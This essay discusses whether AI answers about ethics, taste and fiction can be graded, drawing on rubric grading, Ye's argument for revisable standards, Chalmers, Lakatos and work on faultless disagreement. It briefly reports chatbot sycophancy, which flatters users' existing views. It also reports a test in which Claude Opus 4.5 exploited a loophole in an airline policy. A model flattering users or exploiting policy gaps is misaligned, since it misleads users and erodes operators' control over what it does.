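# Revisable Standards in Ethics, Taste and Creative Writing, and Whether AI Answers Can Be Judged by Them

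## The question and the argument for revisable standards

People constantly judge one answer or work better than another in ethics, taste and creative writing, yet many of them also hold that such judgements are only opinions. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how these two views fit together. The question has recently become a practical one too, because AI systems give moral advice and write fiction, and their developers must decide which outputs to count as good.

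A language model, an AI system that replies to text with text, might receive these three requests. One user asks for the sum of 4,318 and 2,967. Another promised her dying father that she would keep the family house, can no longer afford it, and asks whether it would be wrong to sell. A third wants the opening paragraph of a short story set on a night ferry. The only correct answer to the first is 7,285. Many people would call the requests about the house and the ferry subjective, meaning roughly that no answer is better than another and that an outsider can only report who thinks what.

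On a rival view, standards apply to both of these requests. A standard is anything people use to judge an answer, argument or work as better or worse, such as a rule, a principle, a set of criteria or an exemplary work. Its defenders admit that people revise the standards of ethics and literature, but hold that people have reasons for these revisions and that this is enough to make a grade meaningful.

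### How developers grade an answer

Developers grade a model's answers both to measure how good it is and to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. An inaccurate grade therefore misleads the developer during testing and changes how the model answers when used in training.

An answer key is enough to check the sum. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the procedure in its developer documentation. A program compares the model's output with a correct answer that someone wrote beforehand, and accepts only an exact match. A program can also check the model's code by running it against a set of tests. Tasks whose answers a machine can check in this way are called verifiable tasks, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out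 that this kind of training depends on having a ground truth to check against. But even an answer key may rest on human judgement. Anthropic's example is a set of 1,000 tweets that people labelled for sentiment.

The ferry story has no answer key, so a developer can instead show readers two openings, ask which they prefer, and train another model to predict those preferences as a single number. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that such a number combines an answer's different qualities and gives little idea why the answer did well or badly. They favour the rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights, which AI developers borrowed from education. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for separate qualities, such as pace and imagery. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no questions. For the ferry story, these might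 include whether the paragraph makes readers feel they are on the boat, and whether it withholds something they will want to know.

Somebody still has to apply the rubric. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, rates human experts as the gold standard but also as slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of a model or a person. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating models. Developers can also use the scores to train models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with a judge model that scored answers in medicine and science against rubrics written for each question. Their best method beat training in which a judge simply rated answers on a scale, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond,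 a set of hard science questions. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so part of the larger gain may come from practice at satisfying rubrics.

These grading methods don't settle whether the grade measures anything, because a judge model will return a number for any text and any rubric, including a rubric for ranking favourite colours. The engineers at Anthropic suggest that a good task is one on which two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The sum easily meets that test, but two thoughtful advisers might well disagree about the house.

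### Ye's argument

Andre Ye (2026), in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, argues that questions like the one about the house do have standards, and that people overlook them because they expect every standard to look like those of mathematics or physics. Ye, an AI researcher, says that researchers in the field sort tasks into "objective" and "subjective" and use the label to guide what they build. For objective tasks, they train models on correct answers and measure progress with benchmarks. For subjective tasks, they model opinion, which may be the average view, the spread of views, or the view of the particular user. Ye's complaint is that researchers may come to think subjective tasks require nothing more. Ye does not want to abolish the distinction, and grants that representing opinion is worth doing, since models tend to represent Western, and especially American, outlooks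 better than others.

The essay moves by example. Its argument comes out as four premises and a conclusion:

(P1) Practitioners in these domains hold answers, arguments or works to standards.

(P2) They revise the standards for reasons, chiefly to restore coherence.

(P3) Such revision can improve a standard and not merely change it.

(P4) A standard can support a grade without being fixed, and without the external world fixing it.

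(C) So one can grade AI answers in these domains, and not only match them to the people who hold them.

"Coherence" in (P2) means more than consistency, which is freedom from contradiction. Suppose the woman with the house believes that a promise to a dying parent binds whatever happens, and also feels sure that she may sell. Her beliefs contradict each other, and she could restore consistency by dropping either one. A set of beliefs is coherent when its parts also give one another rational support. Her beliefs would be more coherent if she found a principle that explained why this promise gives way and also fitted her other judgements about promises. For instance, the promise might give way because her father wanted her to be secure and the house was a means to that. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements, and the state in which it ends, reflective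 equilibrium.

A sceptic can accept (P1) and much of (P2), because they only describe what practitioners do. (P3) is harder to accept. Designers can give reasons for raising or lowering hemlines, but few people think skirts have been getting closer to the right length, so a defender of (P3) must explain why moral or literary standards are different. Ye borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself, and that inquirers can question any claim but never all of them at once. Improvement in ethics or criticism might be self-correction of this kind, but this does not yet show that either has improved.

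(P4) looks safer. A teacher can mark a spelling test even though nothing in nature makes "seperate" wrong and English spelling has changed a good deal since Shakespeare. But this example supports only a modest reading of (C), on which an AI answer does well or badly relative to a standard that some community keeps. The sceptic can accept this, since she never denied that a sermon may be good by Calvinist standards. Ye also wants to show that we can give reasons for and against the standards themselves, and that requires (P3) to be true.

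### Two arguments for free will

Ye's main example is whether we have free will, a question that looks like a clear case of mere opinion. Ye gives two arguments that we do. Argument A is that when I decide to raise my hand, I am directly aware of myself as the author of the act, and nobody can deny that awareness, so free will exists. Argument B is that even if earlier physical events cause every later one, people who want to be free want to act on their own reasons and values without being forced, not to be mysteriously exempt from causes. On this argument, a person who deliberates and acts without coercion has what they want, whatever her neurons are doing, and is therefore free in every sense that matters.

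A system that sorts answers by position would group A and B together. Ye expects most people to think B is better, and explains why. A moves from the experience of authorship to the fact of free will without connecting them. It would need a premise such as "whatever we experience so vividly must be so", which fails in familiar cases (everyone experiences the ground as motionless). B addresses the objection it has to answer, that determinism leaves no room for freedom. It distinguishes the freedom people care about from exemption from causation, which they can do without, and gives a reason why determinism leaves that freedom intact. Ye still credits A with an interesting point, that the sense of authorship is part of what people mean by free will. A grader who rewarded that point and took marks off for the missing step would already have the beginnings of a rubric.

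This is good evidence for (P1), but weaker evidence for (C) than it may seem. The rule against missing steps applies to reasoning in general, including in physics and accountancy, so a sceptic can accept it and still maintain that nothing decides between two careful arguments with opposite conclusions. A harder test would be whether people who share B's conclusion could fairly mark B against an equally careful argument that nobody has free will. Ye also has no data on what readers prefer, and because B is longer and more polished than A, some of the preference for B may be for its polish.

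Ye illustrates the practical side with a joke in which a client asks a therapist whether to leave her partner. After long thought, the therapist replies, as a "pluralistically aligned therapist", that the client could leave or stay. Pluralistic alignment is the project of making AI systems reflect a range of human views. Ye, who contributed to an influential position paper on it, objects only to its most basic form, in which the system lists the views and stops. The client needs reasons because she has to decide what to do.

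### Disagreement without end

Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years. If they had standards that separated good answers from bad, one would expect the experts to agree by now. Figures in David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) strengthen this objection. They come from a 2009 survey sent to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, of whom roughly 47% replied. On free will, 59% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the position of argument B. Another 14% chose libertarianism, the view that we have a freedom determinism would rule out, and 12% thought there is no free will. In ethics, the three main families of theory drew 26%, 24% and 18%. On aesthetic value, 41% said it is objective and 35% said it is subjective. The leading view fell short of 60% on 23 of the 30 questions.

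Philosophy has a worse record than mathematics at settling its major problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* had led to universal agreement.

Ye answers the objection with Chalmers's own idea of premise deniability. Mathematicians start from axioms, and experimenters from observations, that nearly everyone in their field treats as undeniable, so their colleagues have to accept what follows. But in philosophy, nearly every argument for a large positive conclusion has a premise or an inference that an opponent can reject without giving up much. An opponent who dislikes the conclusion works backwards to find which premise or inference she would have to reject, and then rejects it.

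Argument B is easy to treat this way. A critic can deny that acting on one's own reasons without coercion is all the freedom that matters. Suppose a manipulator secretly planted an agent's reasons years ago. Nobody coerces the agent, and she deliberates as usual, yet it seems odd to call her free. The compatibilist may then add a condition about where a person's reasons come from, and the critic will have to explain how planted reasons differ from the effects of an ordinary upbringing. Both positions become more detailed, and neither is eliminated. Chalmers calls the usual result "sophisticated disagreement", in which better versions of a view replace crude ones.

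So a dispute is not arbitrary just because it has lasted a long time. The parties can often say which premise they disagree about, and then argue about that. Chalmers also observes that philosophers who reject an argument will often still agree that it is a good one, because its premises have some support apart from its conclusion and it might well persuade someone with no prior view. This helps Ye because it describes a standard that people on opposite sides can apply together.

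The reply still leaves much unanswered. Chalmers uses premise deniability to explain why philosophy has failed to converge. He calls the rarity of consensus and decisive arguments the largest disappointment in the practice of philosophy, and asks why agreed premises do so little to settle the big questions. He considers seven explanations, thinks each may be partly right, and leaves the matter open. One is that some domains have no objective truth for opinion to converge on, and he has some sympathy with this in the case of ethics. A sceptic can therefore accept everything Chalmers says about premises and add that people can deny moral premises so easily because nothing makes them true. What Ye calls "he-said-she-said" would then recur in disputes about the premises.

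Chalmers does not draw the sceptic's conclusion himself. He thinks a good argument can give knowledge to the person who follows it even while her peers reject a premise, but that serious disagreement among experts undermines collective knowledge. That matters for grading because a developer who puts a single mark on a moral answer is acting for many users who do not all share the same premises.

Ye suggests that mathematicians also work with premises that can be denied. The axiom of choice states that, given any collection of non-empty sets, one can take a member from each, even if the collection is infinite and no rule for choosing exists. It seems right on some intuitions and wrong on others. By Ye's account, mathematicians mostly do not worry about whether to accept it, and instead work out what follows with the axiom and what follows without it. A grader could treat the question of the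 house the same way, marking the quality of the reasoning in each answer, whether it starts from the premise that promises to the dead bind the living or from the denial of that premise. But the woman herself cannot act on both premises, because she will either sell the house or not.

### The comparison with mathematics and science

The axiom of choice is one example in a larger parity argument. Mathematics and science also revise their standards, and nobody concludes from this that they have none, so revision doesn't show that ethics or literature lacks standards either.

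Ye's main example is the parallel postulate. Around 300 BCE Euclid based his geometry on five postulates. Given the other four, the fifth is equivalent to the claim that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on that line. Mathematicians found it less obvious than the others and tried for centuries to derive it from them. In the early nineteenth century János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky, working separately, assumed instead that many parallels pass through the point, and found no contradiction in the resulting geometry. Bernhard Riemann later brought the rival geometries under one framework, in which a space can have negative, zero or positive curvature and Euclid's has zero. Eugenio Beltrami then showed how to model the new geometry on a curved surface in ordinary space, so that a contradiction in the new geometry would imply one in Euclid's. Einstein later described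 spacetime with a curvature that varies from place to place.

Mathematicians had changed their standard for an acceptable geometry, for reasons anyone can follow. A geometry no longer had to consist of evident truths about space. But the episode is also awkward for Ye, because its outcome would suit a relativist about ethics. Mathematicians ended up with several geometries, each acceptable on its own assumptions, and stopped asking which was the true one.

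A better case for (P3) comes from Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, which presents a piece of mathematical history as a classroom dialogue. The class is studying polyhedra, solids such as the cube with flat faces. Leonhard Euler had noticed in 1750 that if V is the number of vertices, E of edges and F of faces, then V − E + F = 2. For the cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

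1. Imagine the polyhedron as a hollow rubber surface, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only F has changed, by one, so the task is now to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total as it was.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal costs either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, and the total again stays the same. A single triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

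One counterexample is a cube with a cubic hollow inside it, which gives 4 because its two separate surfaces each contribute 2. Simon Lhuilier got the idea from a mineral collection in which one crystal sat inside another. Another counterexample is a picture frame, which gives 0. A pupil called Delta defends the theorem each time by redefining "polyhedron". Delta first defines it as a surface rather than a solid, then as a surface whose polygons meet two to an edge, and then requires that through any given point there is a plane that cuts the surface in a single polygon. Another pupil, exasperated, proposes defining a polyhedron as whatever satisfies the formula, which would end the argument and leave nothing to investigate. The teacher calls Delta's method "monster-barring" and rejects it because enough ad hoc redefinition can get rid of any counterexample.

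The story is more useful to Ye than another example of change would be, because it supplies a way to tell a good revision from a bad one. Delta's definitions protect the formula but teach the class nothing. As *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) recounts, the formula eventually did mark out a class worth naming, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere without tearing or gluing. That revision explains why the cube obeys the formula and the picture frame does not. We can judge a moral revision the same way. If the woman decides that promises about houses do not count, and has no other use for the exception, she is barring a monster. If she decides that a promise lapses when keeping it would defeat its purpose, she has a principle that she can test on other promises and that might go against her next time. Lakatos describes the dialogue as rationally reconstructed or "distilled"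 history, with the real events in the footnotes, so it is stronger evidence of what a reasonable revision looks like than of how often mathematicians make one.

For science, Ye turns to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn held that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared framework of vocabulary, methods and standards, and that they sometimes judge the framework to be no longer coherent and replace it. The move from Newton's mechanics to general relativity changed which questions physicists thought worth asking as well as what they believed.

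The parity with mathematics ends at proof checking, which a machine can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from Hilbert's list. He had found it with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to make sure the reasoning has no gaps. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), because experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Lakatos had remarked that a suitably programmed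 machine could decide whether an alleged proof in a formal system is a proof, but that no mathematician wanted to follow so dreary a procedure, which computers now carry out.

Such a check still depends on its starting assumptions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend on three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice. A mathematician who doubts that axiom may hesitate to accept the conclusion, but she cannot dispute that it follows from the axioms. The check also relies on human judgement, because experts had to confirm that the formal statement captures what Riemann meant, but number theorists agree that it does.

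Nothing similar settles whether the woman may sell the house. No community has a short list of moral axioms that its members all accept. Even if one did, turning "would it be wrong to sell?" into a formal statement would reopen most of the original dispute. The parity argument shows that "there are no standards" does not follow from "people revise these standards", so it supports (P4), but it cannot supply ethics with the agreed starting points that make a proof compelling.

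### Working within norms and working on them

Ye's title refers to the distinction between working within norms and working on them. People work within norms when they take a set of them as given and produce something that meets them, such as a proof in a formal system or a story in the style of a tradition. Working on norms means making them explicit, laying out alternatives and helping a community decide whether to change them. Norms, for Ye, are rules or standards to which people hold themselves and one another. They do not exist independently of people, but no individual can set them at will, because communities maintain them through institutions such as courts, journals and editors. Ye calls the whole activity "intersubjective rationality".

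Lean's kernel works wholly within norms. So does a judge model that applies a rubric, since its score doesn't show whether the rubric is any good. Bolyai and Lobachevsky, by contrast, worked on norms. Even a task with a mechanical check can require this second kind of work. Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on booking a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although the engineers judged its solution better for the customer. The airline might have judged otherwise. Deciding whether to change the test is work on norms, because running the test cannot show whether its standard is right.

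Ye traces two familiar faults of chatbots to the neglect of this work. One is sycophancy, in which a system flatters the commitments a user already has, so that the user gradually stops examining them. The other is disempowerment, in which people let the system decide what they should do or think because they assume its judgement is better than theirs. In both cases the system has assumed a norm, perhaps that an answer should be what the user wants to hear, and the user mistakes the output for considered judgement. Ye thinks the system should first consider which norm suits the request. Someone who asks whether to fear death may want a rational assessment or help in living well, and a good answer to one request can be a poor answer to the other. Similarly, the woman with the house may want to know what she owes her father, or how to live with a decision she has already made.

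Ye raises the worry that machines that do this would erode people's capacity for judgement, but mostly postpones addressing it. Ye's short answer is that people are less good at knowing what they want than they suppose, and that a well-designed, well-read machine might help them as teachers, therapists and friends do.

Revisable standards also create a difficulty for grading that Ye does not discuss. A grader who had marked Bolyai by Euclid's postulates would have failed him. Likewise, a grader whose rubric rewards respect for promises will mark down both an answer that gives good grounds for thinking a particular promise has lapsed and one that forgets the promise. To tell these answers apart, the grader has to judge the proposed change to the standard, which requires (P3).

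## What it means to call a question subjective

Someone who calls the question of the house subjective could mean any of five things:

- The answer depends on minds. Without people who think, feel and make agreements, there would be nothing to get right.
- The answer is relative to a person or group, so it can be correct for one and incorrect for another.
- Disagreement about it can be faultless, which means that two people can disagree without either of them having made a mistake.
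- Nobody knows a method for settling it.
- It has no determinate answer, not even one that lies beyond everybody's reach.

A question can be subjective in one of these senses without being subjective in the others, though the senses are easy to confuse. The rules of chess depend entirely on minds, since people invented them and could change them, but a player who moves a bishop like a knight has still broken them. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died did not depend on anyone's opinion, but nobody will ever find it out. There is probably no exact number of hairs below which a man counts as bald, although baldness is hardly a matter of taste.

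An answer can also be relative without being a matter of opinion. Max Kölbel (*The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, 2020) points out that whether a person can correctly call a man "my own uncle" depends on who she is. On Kölbel's account, colour depends on minds without being relative. People correctly call things "red" when those things give them a certain visual experience in good conditions, but it is part of the concept that competent viewers in those conditions roughly agree. "Beautiful" also depends on the judge's experience, but people can differ over what is beautiful and still use the word competently.

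In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (2021), the philosopher Crispin Wright distinguishes faultless disagreement from the lack of a method for settling a question. Two people are guessing when there is a fact that neither knows. Most people who say of food that "your opinion is as good as mine" think there is no such fact, so they do not mean "your guess is as good as mine".

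### Disagreement without a mistake

In an earlier paper, *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines such a disagreement as one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel does not say that every dispute about taste is like this. A man who has forgotten what a film star looked like may misjudge whether she was prettier than another, and he can correct his mistake by looking at a photograph.

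Food supplies the most convincing cases. Suppose Ana and Ben eat from the same pot of chilli. They taste it carefully, and neither is missing any fact about it. Three things then seem to be true:

(1) Ana believes that the chilli is tasty.

(2) Ben believes that the chilli is not tasty.

(3) Neither of them has made a mistake.

A short proof, which Wright calls the Simple Deduction, shows that they cannot all be true:

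(4) Suppose the chilli is tasty. Then Ben believes something untrue, so he has made a mistake.

(5) That contradicts (3), so anyone who accepts (3) must conclude that the chilli is not tasty.

(6) But then Ana believes something untrue, so she has made a mistake, which contradicts (3) again.

The proof requires only that Ana accepts one claim that Ben rejects, and that believing something untrue is a mistake. It does not assume that there is a fact of the matter about the chilli.

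The bluntest response is to give up (3) and say that either Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Kölbel objects that people don't treat disagreements about taste this way. When two people disagree about how many others are in the room, they assume somebody has miscounted and look again, but they don't assume anyone is mistaken when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A milder version says that either Ana or Ben has a false belief but isn't to blame for it. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because there would then be a fact about the chilli that one of them gets wrong despite using the right method flawlessly.

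Contextualists deny that Ana and Ben are disputing a single claim. On the simplest version, Ana's words mean that the chilli is tasty to her and Ben's mean that it is not tasty to him, so both statements are true. The problem is that Ana and Ben then no longer disagree. Kölbel adds a case about changing one's mind. On Monday he believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking further, he thinks the first belief was false but the second was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He could not say this if the two beliefs had the same content.

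*Disagreement about Taste*, which defends a form of contextualism, discusses two possible explanations for why Ben still says "no, it isn't". He may be rejecting a presupposition that the speakers share tastes, or they may be arguing about how to use the word. Some disputes do seem to be about usage. In an example from Silk's *Evaluational Adjectives*, two people choosing an ice cream cake for a friend agree about how tasty a cake is, but one thinks they should hold out for a better one. They differ only over how tasty a cake must be to count as tasty. Two others might agree on that threshold but disagree about how tasty the cake is. Graders of the ferry story can differ in both ways, and a clearer pass mark would help only with disagreements about the threshold.

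Relativists keep the single claim and change the principle about mistakes. Kölbel holds that it is a mistake to believe what is untrue from one's own perspective, and that the same claim can be true from Ana's perspective and untrue from Ben's. He compares this to a tensed claim such as "it is raining", which is true at some times and not at others. People cannot pick a perspective at will. Someone revolted by anchovies does not have a perspective from which they are tasty. A person who calls chocolate ice cream delicious but never has the slightest wish to eat it has not understood the word "delicious".

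John MacFarlane's relativism, as Wright presents it, makes a belief's truth depend on the perspective of whoever is assessing it. Ana's and Ben's beliefs are each false when the other assesses them, so each must regard the other as mistaken. Wright concludes that their disagreement is real but not faultless. He makes the opposite complaint about theories, apparently including Kölbel's, on which truth depends on the believer's perspective. On these theories, Ana can grant that Ben judges truly and still keep her own view, so they disagree no more than a New Yorker who says the weather is stifling and a Scot who says it is cool.

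Wright once hoped that intuitionistic logic would help, because it lets one deny that Ana and Ben are both free of error without inferring that one of them has erred. He now thinks this fails, because simply having a view still commits Ana to thinking Ben wrong. He proposes instead that truth amounts to less in some subjects than in others. When Ana calls Ben's opinion about food "false", she only registers her disagreement and does not accuse him of any defect. This saves all of (1) to (3), but it leaves unclear why Ana and Ben would argue. Huw Price, whose work Kölbel discusses, argues that people exchange reasons largely because they take a contradiction as a sign that someone is wrong.

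None of these accounts has won general acceptance, and *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used the same appearances as evidence for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. For grading, a smaller observation of Wright's matters more. "The chilli is tasty" is a riskier thing to say than "I like it", and he lists four circumstances in which a speaker may have to retreat from a claim of the first kind to one of the second:

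- Her own reactions vary from one occasion to the next for no clear reason.
- Nobody else at the table likes it.
- Something has distorted her response, such as the toothpaste still in her mouth.
- A more important value overrides the response. An audience laughed when the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain, until they realised that he was unwell. He was having a fatal heart attack.

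Wright doubts that the last applies to "delicious", because the cruelty behind foie gras may be a reason not to eat it but not a reason to deny that it tastes good. Even so, people hold one another to standards when they talk about food, which is supposed to be the clearest example of a subject without standards.

### Wright's tests

Philosophers who doubt that ethics describes an independent reality have often concluded that moral claims are never true, or that they only express attitudes. In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) thinks they need not accept either conclusion. He offers several tests of how closely a subject resembles a description of an independent world, and on his view a subject that fails them can still contain truths.

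The most important test is cognitive command. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, something must have gone wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. Similarly, a subject has cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it, except in vague cases, involves a fault in how someone formed their view, such as ignorance, bad reasoning or a defect in their faculties.

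"This chilli is tasty" fails. One of the diners may have a cold, but nothing guarantees that one of them does.

"This novel is sentimental" is harder to classify. It means roughly that the book tries to evoke more feeling than its events justify, and many disputes about that involve a fault, such as skipping the middle chapters or taking an ironic narrator at his word. But two attentive readers could agree about every scene and still differ over how much grief a minor character's death deserves. Unless one of them must have misread something, this claim also fails the test, although evidence can resolve far more of the disagreement than it can with the chilli.

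Hardly anyone disputes that cruelty for fun is wrong, but agreement is not enough to show cognitive command. If a man knows exactly what his victim feels, makes no error of logic and still sees nothing wrong, a realist has to find a fault in his thinking besides his failure to see that cruelty is wrong. A Kantian might say that he contradicts himself by claiming a protection that he denies to others. Wright does not discuss this case, but he doubts that disputes over mercy killing or the status of animals must involve a cognitive fault. He also insists that someone who makes no cognitive mistake may still have a moral shortcoming, which others can recognise only from a moral point of view. Anyone who accepts this can condemn the cruel man without finding an error in his reasoning.

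Kölbel points out that if people could in principle know every truth about a subject, then in any disagreement about it one side denies something it could have known. That looks like a cognitive fault, so even taste would pass the test. The test therefore depends on a separate account of which faults are cognitive, and critics have complained that Wright did not supply one.

Another test, the width of cosmological role, is whether the facts in a subject explain anything besides people's attitudes to them. The ice on a pond explains why someone believes that the pond has frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a walker slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. Wright can find nothing that a moral obligation explains unless somebody first appreciates the obligation. Tastiness and sentimentality explain little more. The chillies make Ben sweat whether or not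 the dish is tasty, and a deathbed scene can make readers cry even if they have never wondered whether the book is sentimental. A realist may answer that injustice causes revolts, but Wright would ask whether it does so only through people's sense of being wronged.

Wright also considers whether a claim could be true even if no human could ever recognize that it was. He can make no sense of a joke being funny if no human could ever see that it was. If morality is like comedy in this way, a moral claim can be true in the sense he calls superassertible, which means that people can justify it and the justification survives however much they learn and carefully reconsider. It is hard to think of any discovery that would overturn the case against cruelty for fun, so the claim that such cruelty is wrong could well be true in this sense even if it fails the other two tests.

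Yet morality differs from taste in an important way. Kölbel observes that I can accept that you are using "beautiful" correctly of a painting and still decline to call it beautiful myself. It would be very odd to say the same about "wrong". He considers the view that the correct use of moral words, like that of aesthetic ones, depends on each judge's own responses, and finds it implies that either moral concepts are incoherent or the people who use them are persistently confused about them.

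### What ordinary people say

Psychologists have tested whether people treat morality and taste differently. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and tastes. The students rated how far they agreed with each statement and labelled it true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then told each student that someone else disagreed with some of the student's strong views, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was.

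A student scored 3 for calling a statement true or false and the dissenter mistaken, 1 for calling it an opinion on which neither need be mistaken, and 2 for a mixture. A second experiment, with 76 participants, replaced the labels with the question whether there could be a correct answer. The average scores were:

| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
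| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Behind these averages are large differences between moral questions. In the first experiment, 61% of students called it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, but only 8% called a statement permitting assisted death true and only 2% one permitting abortion, although students on average leaned towards agreeing with both. Strength of feeling does not fully explain these differences, because students agreed that anonymous donations are good almost as firmly as that robbery is bad, yet only 36% called the statement about donations true. In the second experiment, only nine of the 76 students gave the same answer about all eight moral statements, so most were neither objectivists nor subjectivists about ethics as a whole. The question about dissenters covered only statements on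 which a student had a strong view, so the averages in the table reflect firm convictions more than dilemmas like the one over the house.

It is also unclear what the score measures. Someone may answer that neither side need be mistaken out of modesty, or because she imagines that the dissenter had different circumstances in mind. Goodwin and Darley asked participants to explain the disagreement, and in the first experiment they discarded seven of 102 responses because the participant had imagined different circumstances. Their score also combines two of the five senses, since in the second experiment one question was about whether a correct answer exists and the other about whether anyone is at fault. According to Beebe, a follow-up by the same psychologists found that people rate a moral claim as more objective when they think others agree with it, so the answers may partly reflect how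 popular participants think the claim is. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, by Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, reports an experiment comparing this measure with a rival one. Studies across the wider literature are difficult to compare because researchers use "objectivism" and "relativism" for different positions and different words for the same position, as Moss (2025) notes in *Signaling intolerance*.

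*De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of whether people treat beauty as subjective, surveyed more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Respondents considered a disagreement about whether something was beautiful. They could answer, for example, that one side was wrong, that both could be right, or that it made no sense to speak of right and wrong. Answers differed considerably between countries, but most people did not treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for everyone. This counts against Kant's claim that a person who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree.

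Critics of this method reply that the puzzle about taste lies in how people argue, not in the theories they state when asked. People agree that there is no disputing about taste, yet they still dispute about it. *Disputing Taste* describes aesthetic disputes as long exchanges of offering and withdrawing reasons that help form and regulate artistic practices. A survey of explicit beliefs could miss these exchanges and what they do.

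### What the first premise needs

Premise (P1) is that people hold answers and works to standards. This is a claim about what people do, and it can be true even if a question is subjective, in most senses of the word. Standards that depend on minds can still rule things out, as the rules of chess rule out some moves, and so can standards that hold only for one group.

The lack of a method is a bigger problem for grading than for (P1). Editors who have no way to rank two good openings for the ferry story can still reject a third that is set on a train. (P1) also doesn't require every question to have a determinate answer. If the woman's duty to her father and her own security are distinct values with no common measure, there may be no fact about whether she should sell. But "Sell, because promises never matter" would still be a worse answer than one that explained why this promise had lapsed.

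Faultless disagreement would defeat (P1) only if it were universal. If no one could ever be at fault in a moral or literary dispute, the critic who points out a skipped chapter would be correcting nothing, and the standards people appeal to would be a pretence. Wright allows that a nihilist could believe this about morality, but thinks the view contradicts the social facts. He takes two other opponents of moral realism more seriously. One expects moral standards to become more refined and to converge as people work on them. The other thinks the standards are real but parochial, and that how widely they apply is a question for sociology. Both can accept (P1), but they disagree about whether revision can make a standard better (P3).

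## Reflective equilibrium: revising standards by coherence

The woman with the house has to change one of her beliefs about the promise to make them consistent. According to premise (P2), people have reasons for such changes. Philosophers' most developed account of those reasons is the method of reflective equilibrium.

### From logic to ethics

Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), before it had a name. He wanted to know what justifies a rule of logic. People defend a particular inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, but then they have to say what makes the rule valid. Goodman answered that a rule is valid if it fits the inferences people accept. They amend a rule if it allows an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. He conceded that this is circular, but thought that agreement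 between rules and inferences was all the justification either needs.

Sometimes people give up the rule. Logicians in Aristotle's tradition accepted the step from "all A are B" to "some A are B". But "all pupils who cheat are expelled" can be true of a school where nobody has cheated, and "some pupils who cheat are expelled" is then false. Modern logicians therefore dropped the rule. In other cases people give up the inference. A gambler who has seen a coin land heads five times may infer that tails is due, but she has a reason to give up that inference if she accepts that one toss of a fair coin does not affect the next.

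Goodman treated neither side as a foundation. In his wider philosophy, he also denied that experience supplies anything beyond doubt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics. He starts from considered judgements, which people make in conditions that favour good judgement. He leaves out judgements people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He is confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth. He calls the firm convictions "provisional fixed points". Any theory of justice has to fit them, but people may still revise them.

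Rawls then looks for principles that match these judgements by asking which ones people would agree on if none of them knew how rich or talented they were. If these principles conflict with a considered judgement, he can change either his description of this imaginary choice or the judgement. He goes back and forth until the principles and judgements match, and even then a new case or argument may require further changes.

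The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that people hold considered judgements about general matters as well as particular cases. For example, a person may judge that promises matter. Judgements are the moral views a person actually holds, and principles are proposals for representing those views.

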